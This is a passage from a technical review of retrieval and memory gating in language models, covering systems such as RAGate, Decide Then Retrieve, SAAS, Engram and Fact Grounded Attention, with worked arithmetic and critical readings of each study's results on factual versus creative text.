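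The fine-tuned gate misses about 66 of every 100 turns that need knowledge, while the attention classifier misses about 45. But about two thirds of the times the attention classifier opens, the turn doesn't need knowledge, compared with about half for the fine-tuned gate. Both trained gates do far better than chance, but neither is reliable on individual turns.

Adding a draft reply and the names in it made the fine-tuned gate less likely to trigger retrieval. Adding the retrieved text as well cut its recall from 0.23 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the task more complex. Poor search results may also have contributed, because their better search method put the right text in its top three results only 47% of the time. Retrieved text also lowered the attention classifier's F1, but its recall stayed above 0.5.

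Wang and colleagues tested how the gates affected replies by connecting them to a dialogue system built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They scored the replies over 4,964 turns with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with one written by a person.

| Turns with added knowledge | Number of turns | BLEU | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.38 | 9.34 |
| Chosen by the attention classifier | 787 | 12.14 | 9.31 |
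| Chosen at random | 787 | 10.01 | 9.19 |
| Labelled by people | 631 | 11.66 | 9.26 |
| All | 4,964 | 16.08 | 8.37 |

The gate clearly chose better than chance. It opened on 16% of turns and achieved 41% of the improvement from grounding every turn, while opening it on the same number of random turns achieved 9%. This is useful if each search takes substantial resources.

But always adding knowledge gave the best BLEU score by a wide margin, and it also did best on two other measures of similarity to the human replies. Even using the human labels to decide when to add knowledge scored well below always adding it. So by these measures, added knowledge also improved many replies that annotators had marked as not needing it. A more accurate gate trained on the same labels might not close the gap.

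The gate scores better than constant grounding only on the confidence measure. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues took the lowest score (before conversion to a probability) that the model gave any token in each reply, and averaged these over all replies. They cite earlier work linking low confidence to hallucination and conclude that constant grounding increases the risk of false statements.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they did not check whether the replies were true. A model that copies an unfamiliar hotel name from a retrieved text may give the name a low score even though it is correct. The measure also ranks the system with no added knowledge above the gated one, so judging by it alone would favor never retrieving. The drop in confidence from constant grounding also depends on how much text the system adds. It shrank from 10.4% to about 3% when the system used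 only the top result instead of the top three.

Some of the researchers also rated the texts retrieved for 50 turns on which the gate had opened, and found 54% of them useful. They take this as a sign that the gate can predict whether a search will succeed. However, there are no ratings for turns on which the gate stayed shut, so we can't tell whether 54% is high.

### Drafting an answer before deciding

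In the 2026 system Decide Then Retrieve, the gate needs no training. Chen and colleagues have the model answer the question unaided, then calculate the uncertainty of that draft:

*u* = −(1/*T*) × log *P*(answer | question)

*T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *P* is the probability the model gave the whole answer. Dividing by *T* keeps long answers from counting as uncertain just because they are long. The system keeps the draft if *u* is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it retrieves passages and answers again.

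The thresholds they tested are very strict. A threshold of 0.01 requires the model's token probabilities to have a geometric mean of about 99%, and 0.001 requires 99.9%. One low-probability token can lower this mean sharply. A two-token answer with probabilities of 99% and 90% has a *u* of about 0.058, so the system would search. At the strictest threshold, it searched for 92.4% of questions with the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 83.5% with the 72-billion-weight model.

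The full system beat ordinary constant retrieval on average over five sets of factual questions. But it also includes a better search method, which searches once with the question and once with a passage the model writes, then keeps the results that match both. Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn, so the parts' effects can be separated. The figures are average percentages of exactly correct answers, and every version with a gate uses the strictest threshold.

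| System | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, always on | 35.81 | 38.83 |
| Ordinary search, with gate | 35.98 | 39.58 |
| Improved search, always on | 37.84 | 39.84 |
| Improved search, with gate | 37.87 | 40.27 |

For the smaller model, the gate added only 0.03 to 0.17 points and the improved search about 2, so almost all of the gain came from finding better passages. The gate did more for the larger model, which has more stored knowledge that bad passages can disturb. On TriviaQA, with the looser threshold of 0.01, the larger model searched for only 54.4% of questions and got 67.24% of all questions exactly right, compared with 64.62% when it always used the improved search. Uncertainty seems most useful as a signal when a model already knows many of the answers.

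The method would probably fail on a poem. Few words in a good poem are 99% predictable, so a draft would exceed every threshold that Chen and colleagues tried and trigger a search. A much looser threshold could prevent this, but it would also let through many uncertain factual answers without a search.

### Searching between steps of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and may discover halfway through that they lack a fact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, designed a gate called REALM-Retrieve for this situation. A small classifier divides the working into steps averaging 127 tokens, each of which completes one inference. At the end of a step, the system combines three signals:

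uncertainty = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × entity doubt + 0.25 × disagreement

The system measures stated doubt by asking the model to rate its confidence in its current conclusion from 0 to 100. It measures entity doubt by looking up each name in the document collection and checking how thin or ambiguous the matches are, and disagreement by sampling three alternative continuations at important steps. Another small network takes this score, the reasoning so far and the history of earlier searches as input, and the system searches if the network's output exceeds 0.65. The network's training rewards correct answers and penalizes each search and any delay.

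To answer one example question, the model has to work out when the Berlin Wall came down, which film took the Best Picture award for that year, and who its director was. The model recalled the year with little doubt, so the system did not search for it. It searched to check which film had won, and again for the director. A method that searches after every sentence used four searches on the same question.

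The main tests used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require two to four linked facts, REALM-Retrieve scored an F1 of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question. Searching after every sentence scored 65.4 with 3.4 searches, and a single search at the start scored 59.4. When Guo and colleagues kept the number of searches at 1.8 but replaced the uncertainty score with random values, F1 fell to 62.7. This is good evidence that the timing of searches matters as well as their number. For 12% of questions, mostly simple ones, a single search at the start worked better.

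The failures are more informative about creative work. Guo and colleagues sorted 847 failed questions by cause. In 43%, the collection lacked the needed information, and in 26% the system wrote a poor query. In the remaining 31%, the system searched while the model was still exploring approaches, and the results committed the model to one too early. Uncertainty is normal while a model compares ideas, so a gate that responds to uncertainty may interrupt it when no fact is needed. Planning a story involves similar exploration, although Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions.

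### Training a model to search less

All of these systems add a gate to a model or use a decision the model already makes. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to make better decisions. The model attempts each training question many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the highest reward.

A reward for correct answers alone teaches the model to search almost every time. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, saw attempts without a search nearly disappear within 50 training steps. The obvious remedy is to charge for each search. *AdaSearch* (2025) gives the simplest form of this reward:

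reward = 1 − λ × (number of searches) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

λ sets how much each search reduces the reward. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time unaided, or 80% of the time after one search. Its expected reward is 0.75 without the search and 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72 with it, so training favours not searching, even though searching is more accurate. A fixed penalty can therefore suppress useful searches as well as wasteful ones. When Tang and colleagues tried one, accuracy fell below that of the model trained only on correct answers, and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

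Later rewards discourage only searches that seem avoidable. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions the model can answer unaided. A variant in *AdaSearch* instead gives a bonus for searching on questions the model usually gets wrong and for not searching on the rest.

Tang and colleagues' system, SAAS, checks during training which questions need a search. The model attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. The penalty then depends on the results:

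- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs a fixed amount.
- If no attempt without search is correct but some with search are, only searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt cost anything.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

For example, if correct attempts at a difficult question used two, three and five searches, the attempt with five is penalized for three of them. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers and starts only after the model has learned to use search. Without that delay, average accuracy for a model with 3 billion weights fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

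The repeated checks matter because the model changes during training. In a preliminary run, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels fixed before training therefore became outdated during training, and using them in SAAS lowered accuracy to 42.8%.

Across seven collections of factual questions, SAAS with a 7-billion-weight model averaged 48.7% accuracy and 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, an earlier system that rewards informative searches, averaged 49.8% and 2.19 searches. The average loss of about one point seems small for less than half as many searches, but the gap was 8 points on Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. SAAS may have skipped searches it needed there, though the two systems also differ in other ways. SAAS also still searched for nearly half of the questions it could answer unaided.

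*APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) taught a model a similar decision by fine-tuning it on 14,604 worked examples, which include a check on whether the facts gathered so far are enough to answer each part of a question. This fine-tuning does not penalise searches, so it teaches the model to recognise sufficient evidence but does not directly train it to search less.

Rewards like these need a correct answer for comparison, so builders can't apply them directly to creative writing. Most gates weren't tested on creative writing either. Marina, Guo, Tang and both groups led by a Chen used factual questions, *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* used mathematics, and RAGate's conversations were about practical tasks. *RAT* (2024) applies retrieval to creative writing, but it drafts a text, writes a search query and revises the draft using the results, without a gate to decide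 whether to search. Of the gates described here, only the four in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark were tested on a class of prompts that includes requests for poems, and that benchmark scored the decision to retrieve, not the poems.

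## Gates inside the network

A retrieval gate controls whether the model receives outside text, while a gate inside the network controls how strongly a stored vector (a list of numbers) changes the model's calculations. The gate inside the network recalculates this strength at every token. The stored vectors usually come from a table the model learned during training, so they are parametric knowledge. But the table is separate from the rest of the weights, so researchers can remove it, edit it and measure how much of it the gate lets through.

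### Copy gates and nearest neighbours

Summarisation systems of the 2010s already had soft gates. At each step, the network produced one set of probabilities over its vocabulary and another over the words of the article it was summarising. A copy gate set how much weight each got, so the system could copy an unusual surname that it would rarely have generated from its vocabulary alone.

Nearest-neighbour language models applied the same idea to a large store of text. *Mixture-of-Memories* describes such a store as a collection of internal states, each of which leads to a continuation. The model looks for the stored states most similar to its current one, turns their next tokens into probabilities, and mixes these with its own:

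p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_base(token) + λ × p_neighbours(token)

The interpolation weight λ was normally a constant. Suppose it is 0.25, and the right answer to a factual question has a probability of 0.10 in the base model and 0.90 among the neighbours. The mixture gives it 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, three times the base model's probability. But if the best next word in a poem is a surprising one that none of the neighbours contains, the same weight cuts that word's probability by a quarter. Letting λ vary with the context turns it into a soft gate, which could in principle avoid this loss.

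### One token through Engram

Searching a store at every token is slow. Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up rows in a table instead. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste computation recognising familiar phrases. They cite an experiment in which a model read "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its first three layers treated "Wales" as a country, the next two recognised the title, and only the sixth identified the person. A table could supply that association in one step.

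Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. Engram then does the following:

1. It treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, and takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales").
2. A hash function, a fixed formula that converts any sequence into a row number, picks a row of the table. Different sequences can land on the same row by accident, so the 27-billion-weight version uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the 16 rows into one memory vector.
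3. Two learned matrices convert the memory vector into a *key*, which serves for comparison, and a *value*, which holds the content to add.
4. The module compares the key with the hidden state, the running list of numbers that represents the current token and what the model has gathered from the text before it.
5. A sigmoid function converts the result into a gate between 0 and 1. The module multiplies the value by the gate, blends in the gated values of a few earlier tokens, and adds the result to the hidden state.

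The comparison and the gate are:

score = (hidden state · key) / √d

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in each list. The module first rescales each list to a root mean square of 1.

This invented example uses vectors with four entries instead of the real 2,560 and leaves out the blending of earlier tokens. The key for "Princess of Wales" is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the value is (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.6). In one context the hidden state is (1, 1, −1, 1). The products of the matching key and hidden-state entries add up to 2, dividing by √4 gives a score of 1, and the gate is 0.73. The module therefore adds (0.29, 0, −0.15, 0.44), and the new hidden state is (1.29, 1, −1.15, 1.44). In another context the hidden state is (−1, −1, 1, −1). The score is −1, the gate is 0.27, and the module adds only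 (0.11, 0, −0.05, 0.16).

A novel and an encyclopaedia that both contain "Princess of Wales" retrieve the same rows, so within the module only the gate can treat them differently. A key unrelated to the hidden state gives a score of 0, which leaves the gate half open at 0.5. The gate gets close to 0 only when the key points away from the hidden state.

The module's position affects how much context the gate can use. In a 12-layer test model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and became steadily less useful in later layers, because earlier layers had already done the computation the table was meant to save. But they point out that early hidden states contain little of the wider context, which makes the gate less precise. Recognizing that a passage belongs to a story often requires that context, so the best layer for looking up phrases is probably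 a poor one for judging genre. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better than using layer 2 alone. The 27-billion-weight model has modules at layers 2 and 15.

### What opens the gate

Cheng and colleagues plotted gate values over sample sentences. The gate opened most strongly on the last token of familiar sequences, including names such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and the Chinese for "Four Great Inventions". It also opened at the end of "By the way", which conveys no fact. The gate seems to respond to stock phrases, which include many names.

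The plots show only the gates that corresponded most closely to completed phrases. The model processes each token in four parallel branches and has modules at two layers, so each token has eight gates. Some branches had no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

Two newer models use this kind of memory on a larger scale. The memory in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 768 million rows, which take up about 40% of the model's stored size, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 320 million. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the gates in both models. One example is the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", about a little-known novel by Anthony Burgess. In one branch of DeepSeek's model, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". All of these values are below 0.5, so the match scores were negative,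 though closer to zero for "Pianoplayers" than for "The".

Rare sequences generally got larger gates than common ones. This seems closer to looking up facts than the "By the way" example does, since rare sequences are often names. But an unusual image in a poem is also a rare sequence, and the measurements don't show that the gate would treat it differently from an obscure title.

The gate also depends on context, especially in the later module. Chen and colleagues tracked one row that the model reads for the words "a good". At layer 15, the squared gate, summed over the four branches, was 57 times as large in "the key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". For rows that appeared at least 20 times in ordinary English documents, the squared gate at the 90th percentile was typically 8.8 times that at the 10th percentile in layer 15, but only 2.1 times in layer 2. If such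 a gate responds to genre, the effect is more likely to appear in the later layer.

Lngram, a descendant of Engram, builds its lookup codes from the hidden state instead of from the tokens. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) show gate values for two phrases. These also peaked on the final word, but at only 0.085 for "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and 0.077 for "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales". They describe the gating as continuous modulation, not a binary switch. A small gate does not necessarily mean a small effect, because the network can compensate by learning larger values. For the same reason, a gate of 0.08 in one model is not comparable to 0.25 in another, and a builder could not apply a cut-off chosen for one model to the other.

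### Removing and editing the memory

Cheng and colleagues switched off the table's output in the finished 27-billion-weight model to measure what the table contributes. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29–44% of its original performance, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept 81–93%. The researchers warn that the test exaggerates some losses because the model was never trained to run without the table. They therefore report only these two groups of tasks, which showed the largest and smallest losses.

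The table seems to improve the model's reasoning more than its factual knowledge. Compared with a model of the same size that had no table, it raised the score on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people, places and works, from 19.2% to 19.4%. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was 5 points. The table mostly took over facts that the rest of the network would otherwise have stored, which seems to have left the network more capacity for other work.

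Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the two larger models by setting every row to zero. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | −36.8 | −12.9 |
| TriviaQA | −14.4 | −9.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | −9.3 | −5.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese school and professional subjects) | −8.1 | −4.5 |

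Without the table, DeepSeek's model lost about 70% of its correct answers on PopQA but only about 17% on TriviaQA, so it relies on the table mainly for obscure facts. Its wrong answers were still well formed, which makes the loss as hard to notice as a gate that fails to open when it should.

Editing the table can also change a fact the model gives. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the rows that a name retrieves, until the model gives a new answer, for example that Alex works at Lab N instead of Lab M. On CounterFact, a standard test of such edits, 99.5% of edits succeeded, and 97.0% still held when the question was reworded. The score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 86.8% to 85.2%.

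This makes the table more like an external source, since an operator can correct it without retraining the model. But an edit applies wherever its token sequences occur, so a short story about a different Alex could retrieve the altered rows, and the gate would have to suppress them. Cai and colleagues reduce the risk by making smaller changes to rows that many texts share, but they did not test the method on stories.

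### Gate values and usefulness

A gate could respond sensibly to phrases and still open where the lookup doesn't help. A direct test would run the model with and without the lookup at each position and check whether gate values are large where the improvements are large. None of these studies ran exactly this test, but several came close, and their results conflict.

Lin (2026) gives the most sceptical account of these gates in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*. Lin trained a small model with an Engram table, grouped about 820,000 positions by gate value, and calculated each group's average loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. The average loss was highest where the gate was most open, at 5.28 for gates between 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 3.90 for gates between 0.2 and 0.4.

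Lin takes this as evidence that the gate is mismatched. Early in training, common sequences were easier to predict, and the gate came to favour them. Later they became harder to predict than rare ones, but the gate still favoured them, by a shrinking margin. This explanation is plausible, but the loss figures alone don't establish it. Even a perfect gate would open where the model needed help, and losses would tend to be high at those positions. We would need the loss at the same positions with the lookup removed to tell whether the gate raises the loss or opens where it would already be high.

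The result may also be specific to a model early in training. Lin's model was trained on about 82 million tokens, while Cheng and colleagues' model was trained on 262 billion. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation is reversed in the two large models, where rare sequences get the larger gates.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives more favourable evidence, although they designed it to save memory. They compressed the table to about one bit per number, which lowered DeepSeek's PopQA score from 52.4% to 48.5%. They then restored some precision to 41% of the lookups and compared ways of choosing which ones. Choosing by a score that combines the gate with the size of the stored row recovered 96% of the accuracy that restoring every lookup would recover, compared with 41% for choosing at random and 34% for choosing the most common rows.

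For questions about obscure subjects, large gates tend to mark the lookups that supply the answer. Some of this is arithmetic, because a large gate magnifies any error in the row it multiplies. The experiment shows that the gate can rank lookups by importance within a factual question. It did not test whether the gate closes when no fact is needed, because all the questions were factual.

A result from Zheng and colleagues bears more directly on whether gates close. They added an Lngram memory to Qwen3-1.7B, a small, already trained model, and trained only the new part on about 16 million driving examples. The score on one driving exam rose from 50.6% to 55.7%, but the average over five general tests, on subjects such as science and common sense, fell from 72.6% to 67.0%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data lowered that average less, to 69.6%.

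The original weights had not changed, so the whole loss on the general tests came from what the memory added, and a fully shut gate would have prevented it. This is false opening on a large scale, and the likely cause is the training data, which was nearly all about driving. The new part therefore had little opportunity to learn when to keep the gate shut.

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in scientific reasoning. With a memory, Qwen3-8B put the steps of 43% of laboratory protocols in exactly the right order, up from 39% without it. In a fine-tuned version of the same model, the memory lowered accuracy on questions about protocols from 60% to 39%. The memory's own gate evidently did not prevent this drop.

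Their remedy was to put further gates on top of the existing one:

added content = request gate × location setting × built-in gate × value

The request gate is set to 0 or 1 before the model starts, based on features of the request such as how much specialist knowledge it seems to call for. The location setting controls which layers may use the memory, whether they use it while reading the request or while writing the answer, and how strongly. With both, accuracy on the protocol questions was 61%. The combination also did better than switching the memory on at random for the same share of requests.

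This design is useful for keeping factual material out of creative text because a prompt-level gate can use the whole request and a token-level gate can then make finer adjustments. But Bi and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each task and model family, so a system that receives a mixture of requests would first have to identify the task in each one.

### An answer-level gate in Mixture-of-Memories

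*Mixture-of-Memories* separates the two jobs in another way. Its memories fall into two groups, with a different kind of gate for each.

The first group consists of two trained networks that imitate the effect of retrieval without searching. At every token, a small router weights these networks and the base model using four measurements: the base model's uncertainty, how far its top choice leads the second, and how much each network's predictions differ from the base model's. Because the networks' knowledge is fixed by training, a router can learn when each one is useful.

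The other memory is a list of questions and answers that an operator can add to at any time. The researchers keep it separate from the router because a router trained while the list is empty learns to ignore the list, and keeps ignoring it after someone fills it. The list instead has its own gate, which makes one decision for the whole answer.

This gate is needed because the search always returns the closest entry, however far off it is. Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, and the list has no entry for that book but does have one for *The Piano Lesson*. The search may well return August Wilson, who wrote the second. To estimate the probability that the retrieved answer is correct, the gate combines five clues:

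- how well the stored question matches the user's question
- how far the best match leads the second best
- how many words the two questions share
- whether the other close matches give the same answer
- how likely the rest of the system thinks the first token of the retrieved answer is

In the example, the shared words "who wrote The" would count in favour of August Wilson. A narrow lead over other entries about authors, disagreement among their answers and a low probability for "August" would count against that answer.

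If the estimate reaches a threshold, the gate opens and the system mixes in the stored answer with a weight of 0.8. Despite the fractional weight, this works as a hard gate. The stored token gets a probability of at least 0.8 and all other tokens together have at most 0.2, so a system that always picks the most probable token will copy the stored answer word for word. If the estimate falls short, the weight is 0 and the list has no influence, which Engram's sigmoid can't achieve.

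During this memory's training, a token-level gate sets the mixing weight λ. For questions where the list should have no influence, including those whose answer is missing from it, training adds a penalty of −log(1 − λ), which pushes the gate to close. The penalty is 1.61 at a weight of 0.8 and only 0.11 at a weight of 0.1. The Lngram memory trained on driving data had no comparable penalty.

The complete system raised the average score on factual questions by 15.6% relative to Mistral-7B alone and 10.9% relative to Llama 3.1 8B alone. These figures combine the effects of the two trained networks, the router and the list, so they do not measure how often the answer-level gate is right. The design also assumes that every request has a correct answer to copy. A request for a poem about peonies would still retrieve the nearest entry, perhaps one on when peonies flower. The gate would probably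 be right to reject that entry, but it would do so because the questions match poorly, without recognising that the request is for a poem.

### What next-token training rewards

Engram's gate gets no labels. It learns along with the rest of the model from one objective, which is to give a high probability to whatever token comes next in the training text. The simple mixture from the start of this section shows what that objective teaches. If *g* is the gate, the loss is −log(p_mixed), and opening the gate slightly changes the loss at this rate:

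rate of change = −(p_memory − p_base) / p_mixed

All three probabilities are for the token that actually came next, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true. If the memory gave that token a higher probability than the base model did, the rate is negative, so opening the gate reduces the loss and training pushes it open. Training pushes the gate shut when the memory gave the token a lower probability.

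A history book might contain the words "The Great Fire of London began in Pudding", followed by "Lane", and a fairy tale might end with "They lived happily ever", followed by "after". If the base model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 in both cases, the memory gives it 0.9 and the gate is at 0.5, then the mixed probability is 0.75 and the rate is −0.3/0.75 = −0.4 for both, so training pushes the gate open equally strongly for the fairy tale and the historical fact. In Engram, the gated value passes through many more layers before it affects any probability, so the full formula is longer, but the direction of the push still depends only on whether the added value makes the next token more likely.

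Measurements on books fit this account. After training on long texts, Cheng and colleagues' model with a table had a perplexity (a version of the loss, where lower is better) of 4.14 on long books, compared with 4.38 for the model without one. The improvement was smaller on research papers, where perplexity was 2.82 with the table and 2.91 without it. Zheng and colleagues also found lower perplexity with their memory throughout long passages from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. Both sets of books may mix fiction with non-fiction, and the comparisons are between whole models, not gate values, but these results don't suggest that such a memory is useful only for factual prose.

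*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* shows the same principle with a memory of recently read text. In models whose attention could already reach all the earlier text in the window, gate values gathered near zero because the memory added little to the predictions. When the researchers usually restricted attention to the last 512 tokens during training, the model used the memory more because it helped more with prediction, even though the facts in the text were the same.

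Next-token training might still teach a gate something about genre indirectly. Suppose the table links "Princess of Wales" with Diana, and a novel gives the title to an invented character called Maud. The stored value would make "Diana" more likely where the text says "Maud", which would raise the loss, and training would lower the gate's value in similar contexts. After enough novels, the gate might start to respond to signs of fiction.

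The gate would learn to close only where real-world associations make its predictions worse. A historical novel with accurate dates would train it to stay open. So would a popular misconception, because if thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, a memory that supplies the claim helps predict those pages. The gate would therefore separate text that follows familiar patterns from text that departs from them. This overlaps with the distinction between fact and fiction, but the gate would wrongly open for a formulaic romance and close for an obscure scientific finding.

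A builder who wants the gate to follow genre therefore has to add a signal that depends on genre. One option is to train the gate on labelled examples, as Gupta does with silver labels for the attention-level gate in Fact Grounded Attention. Another is to extend the closing penalty from *Mixture-of-Memories* to stories and poems, so that training penalizes an open gate there even when it improves the prediction. Applying the penalty to every token of a story would also teach the gate to stay shut for a real date in a historical novel. To avoid this, the builder would need labels for individual passages or tokens, which take much more work to produce than one label per prompt.

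## Fact Grounded Attention: the direct claim and what was tested

In *Fact Grounded Attention* (FGA), Gupta trains a gate inside the network on labelled examples and describes it as activating for factual contexts "while remaining dormant for creative tasks". This is probably the most direct published claim that a learned gate can tell factual text from creative text. FGA connects a database of product specifications to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024. After training, the model with FGA answered 99.7% of specification questions correctly, compared with 6.3% for the unmodified model. Gupta reports these results in detail but gives very little evidence about creative text.

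### How a database entry changes attention

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, which gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The scores therefore determine how much of each token's value goes into the output.

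FGA changes only the scores. For the question "What is the battery capacity of the iPhone 15 Pro?", it does the following:

1. A rule-based recogniser finds the product name and links it to a database entry.
2. The system fetches the entry's fact vector, a list of numbers that encodes the product's recorded attributes.
3. A projection matrix converts the fact vector into a key. Comparing this key with each token's query gives an affinity between that token and the product.
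4. An assignment matrix marks the tokens that make up the product name ("iPhone", "15" and "Pro"). Multiplying the affinities by this matrix gives the grounding matrix G, which is the same size as the table of attention scores.
5. The gate scales G, and the system adds the result to the scores.

In symbols:

B = Q K_factᵀ / √d

G = B A

new scores = S + α G

Here Q contains the queries, K_fact contains the keys made from the fact vectors, d is the length of a key, A is the assignment matrix, S contains the ordinary scores, and α is the gate. Gupta makes this change in the top eight layers of the model.

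The gate is

α = sigmoid(W[Q; C] + b)

where W and b are learned and [Q; C] is the query joined to a list of context features. These features include how densely the text names known entities and whether it looks like a question.

When α reaches a threshold, typically 0.8, the system also gives any token inconsistent with the retrieved facts a score of minus infinity, so its probability is zero. FGA therefore has a soft gate on attention and a hard gate on the output, both controlled by α.

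### What the factor of 55 means

Gupta illustrates the effect on attention with a gate of 0.8 and a grounding score g of 5. Adding 0.8 × 5 = 4 to a token's score before the softmax multiplies its weight by e⁴, or about 55, relative to a token whose score is unchanged. Gupta calls this a 55-fold boost in probability.

The tokens' share of attention grows by less than a factor of 55 because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the three tokens of "iPhone 15 Pro" together receive 10% of the attention at some position, and FGA adds 4 to each of their scores. Their share becomes (0.10 × 54.6) / (0.10 × 54.6 + 0.90), or 86%, which is about nine times the original share.

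These figures also describe attention weights, not next-word probabilities. The model now draws 86% of its information at that position from the product's name, but this doesn't make it 86% likely to state the right battery capacity, or 55 times as likely as before. Gupta calls 0.8 and 5 typical values but reports no measured grounding scores.

By the same formula, "dormant" grounding would still have some effect on a story that mentions a phone. When Gupta sets the gate by hand, he gives text that isn't a question a value of 0.1 in the description of the method and 0.2 in the experiments. At 0.2, a grounding score of 5 would still multiply the relative weight by e¹, or 2.7, and raise the product name's share of attention from 10% to 23%. The learned gate might go lower, but a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero.

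### Training the gate

Training leaves the language model's own weights fixed and adjusts 2.1 million others, which belong to the gate and the projection matrix. It minimises this loss:

total loss = language loss + β₁ × gate loss + β₂ × consistency loss + β₃ × calibration loss + β₄ × |α|

The language loss rewards predicting the next token, and the gate loss penalises disagreement with the silver labels. The calibration term should make the gate's scores match how often grounding is needed. The last term, a sparsity penalty, increases the loss whenever the gate opens, which pushes the gate towards zero unless opening it reduces the other losses. Gupta does not give the values of the four β weights.

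The training data are 10,000 question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, with silver labels based on whether each answer aligns with the database. A gate trained on these pairs could learn to recognise what the database covers, but the pairs include no poems or stories.

Nearly all the labels would also be "shut" if they came from the only database Gupta describes, which covers 47 smartphones, 52 laptops and 38 electric vehicles, with 11 or 12 attributes for each. Natural Questions came out in 2019, years before products such as the iPhone 15 Pro, so hardly any of its answers could match this database. A gate trained on these labels should stay closed. Gupta probably used a larger database for training, or a loose matching rule, but describes neither.

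The same gap affects the results on public benchmarks. After training, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 41.2% on Natural Questions and from 12.3% to 38.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. A database of phones, laptops and cars could not supply those answers. Without knowing what the system looked up, we can't tell how much evidence these gains provide about the gate.

### Results on product specifications

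The main test has 1,107 questions, 369 for each type of product. Some have a single figure as the answer, and others are designed to make the language model confuse similar products, such as the iPhone 15 and the iPhone 15 Pro. Gupta compared the unmodified model with two versions of FGA, one with a gate set by hand to 0.8 for questions and a random projection matrix, and one in which both are trained.

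| System | Phones | Laptops | Electric vehicles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| FGA, hand-set gate | 84.6% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| FGA, after training | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |

The counts for the trained system add up to 1,105 correct answers, although Gupta gives the total as 1,104. The difference is trivial.

An answer counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the database. For one question, the unmodified model said that the Tesla Model Y Long Range has five seats. Gupta marks five as wrong and seven as right, while describing the error as confusion about the "standard configuration". A system that repeats its database will score well on such a question even if the entry isn't the best answer.

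Gupta also compares FGA with other methods on the same questions. Fine-tuning the model reached 22.1%, Self-RAG 41.2%, and constrained decoding, which limits the output vocabulary without changing attention, 52.3%. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, which is to paste the product's database entry into the prompt. FGA already needs a recogniser to find the right entry, so this baseline would show whether changing attention achieves anything that adding a few lines of text would not.

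### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or damages one part of a system to measure its contribution. Gupta ran these on the trained version:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Gate always open | 71.4% |
| No vocabulary limit | 79.2% |
| Vocabulary limit only, no change to attention | 61.8% |
| No assignment of facts to product names | 42.3% |
| Half of the database missing | 52.1% |
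| Errors in 20% of entity links | 78.4% |

When the database or recogniser is damaged, accuracy is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If half the facts are missing, and the system gets 99.7% of the covered questions and 6.3% of the others right, total accuracy should be about 53%. Gupta measured 52.1%. If 20% of the links are wrong and every affected answer is wrong too, accuracy should be about 80%. Gupta measured 78.4%. FGA therefore seems to add almost nothing when the database lacks a fact, and a wrong link nearly always produces a wrong answer.

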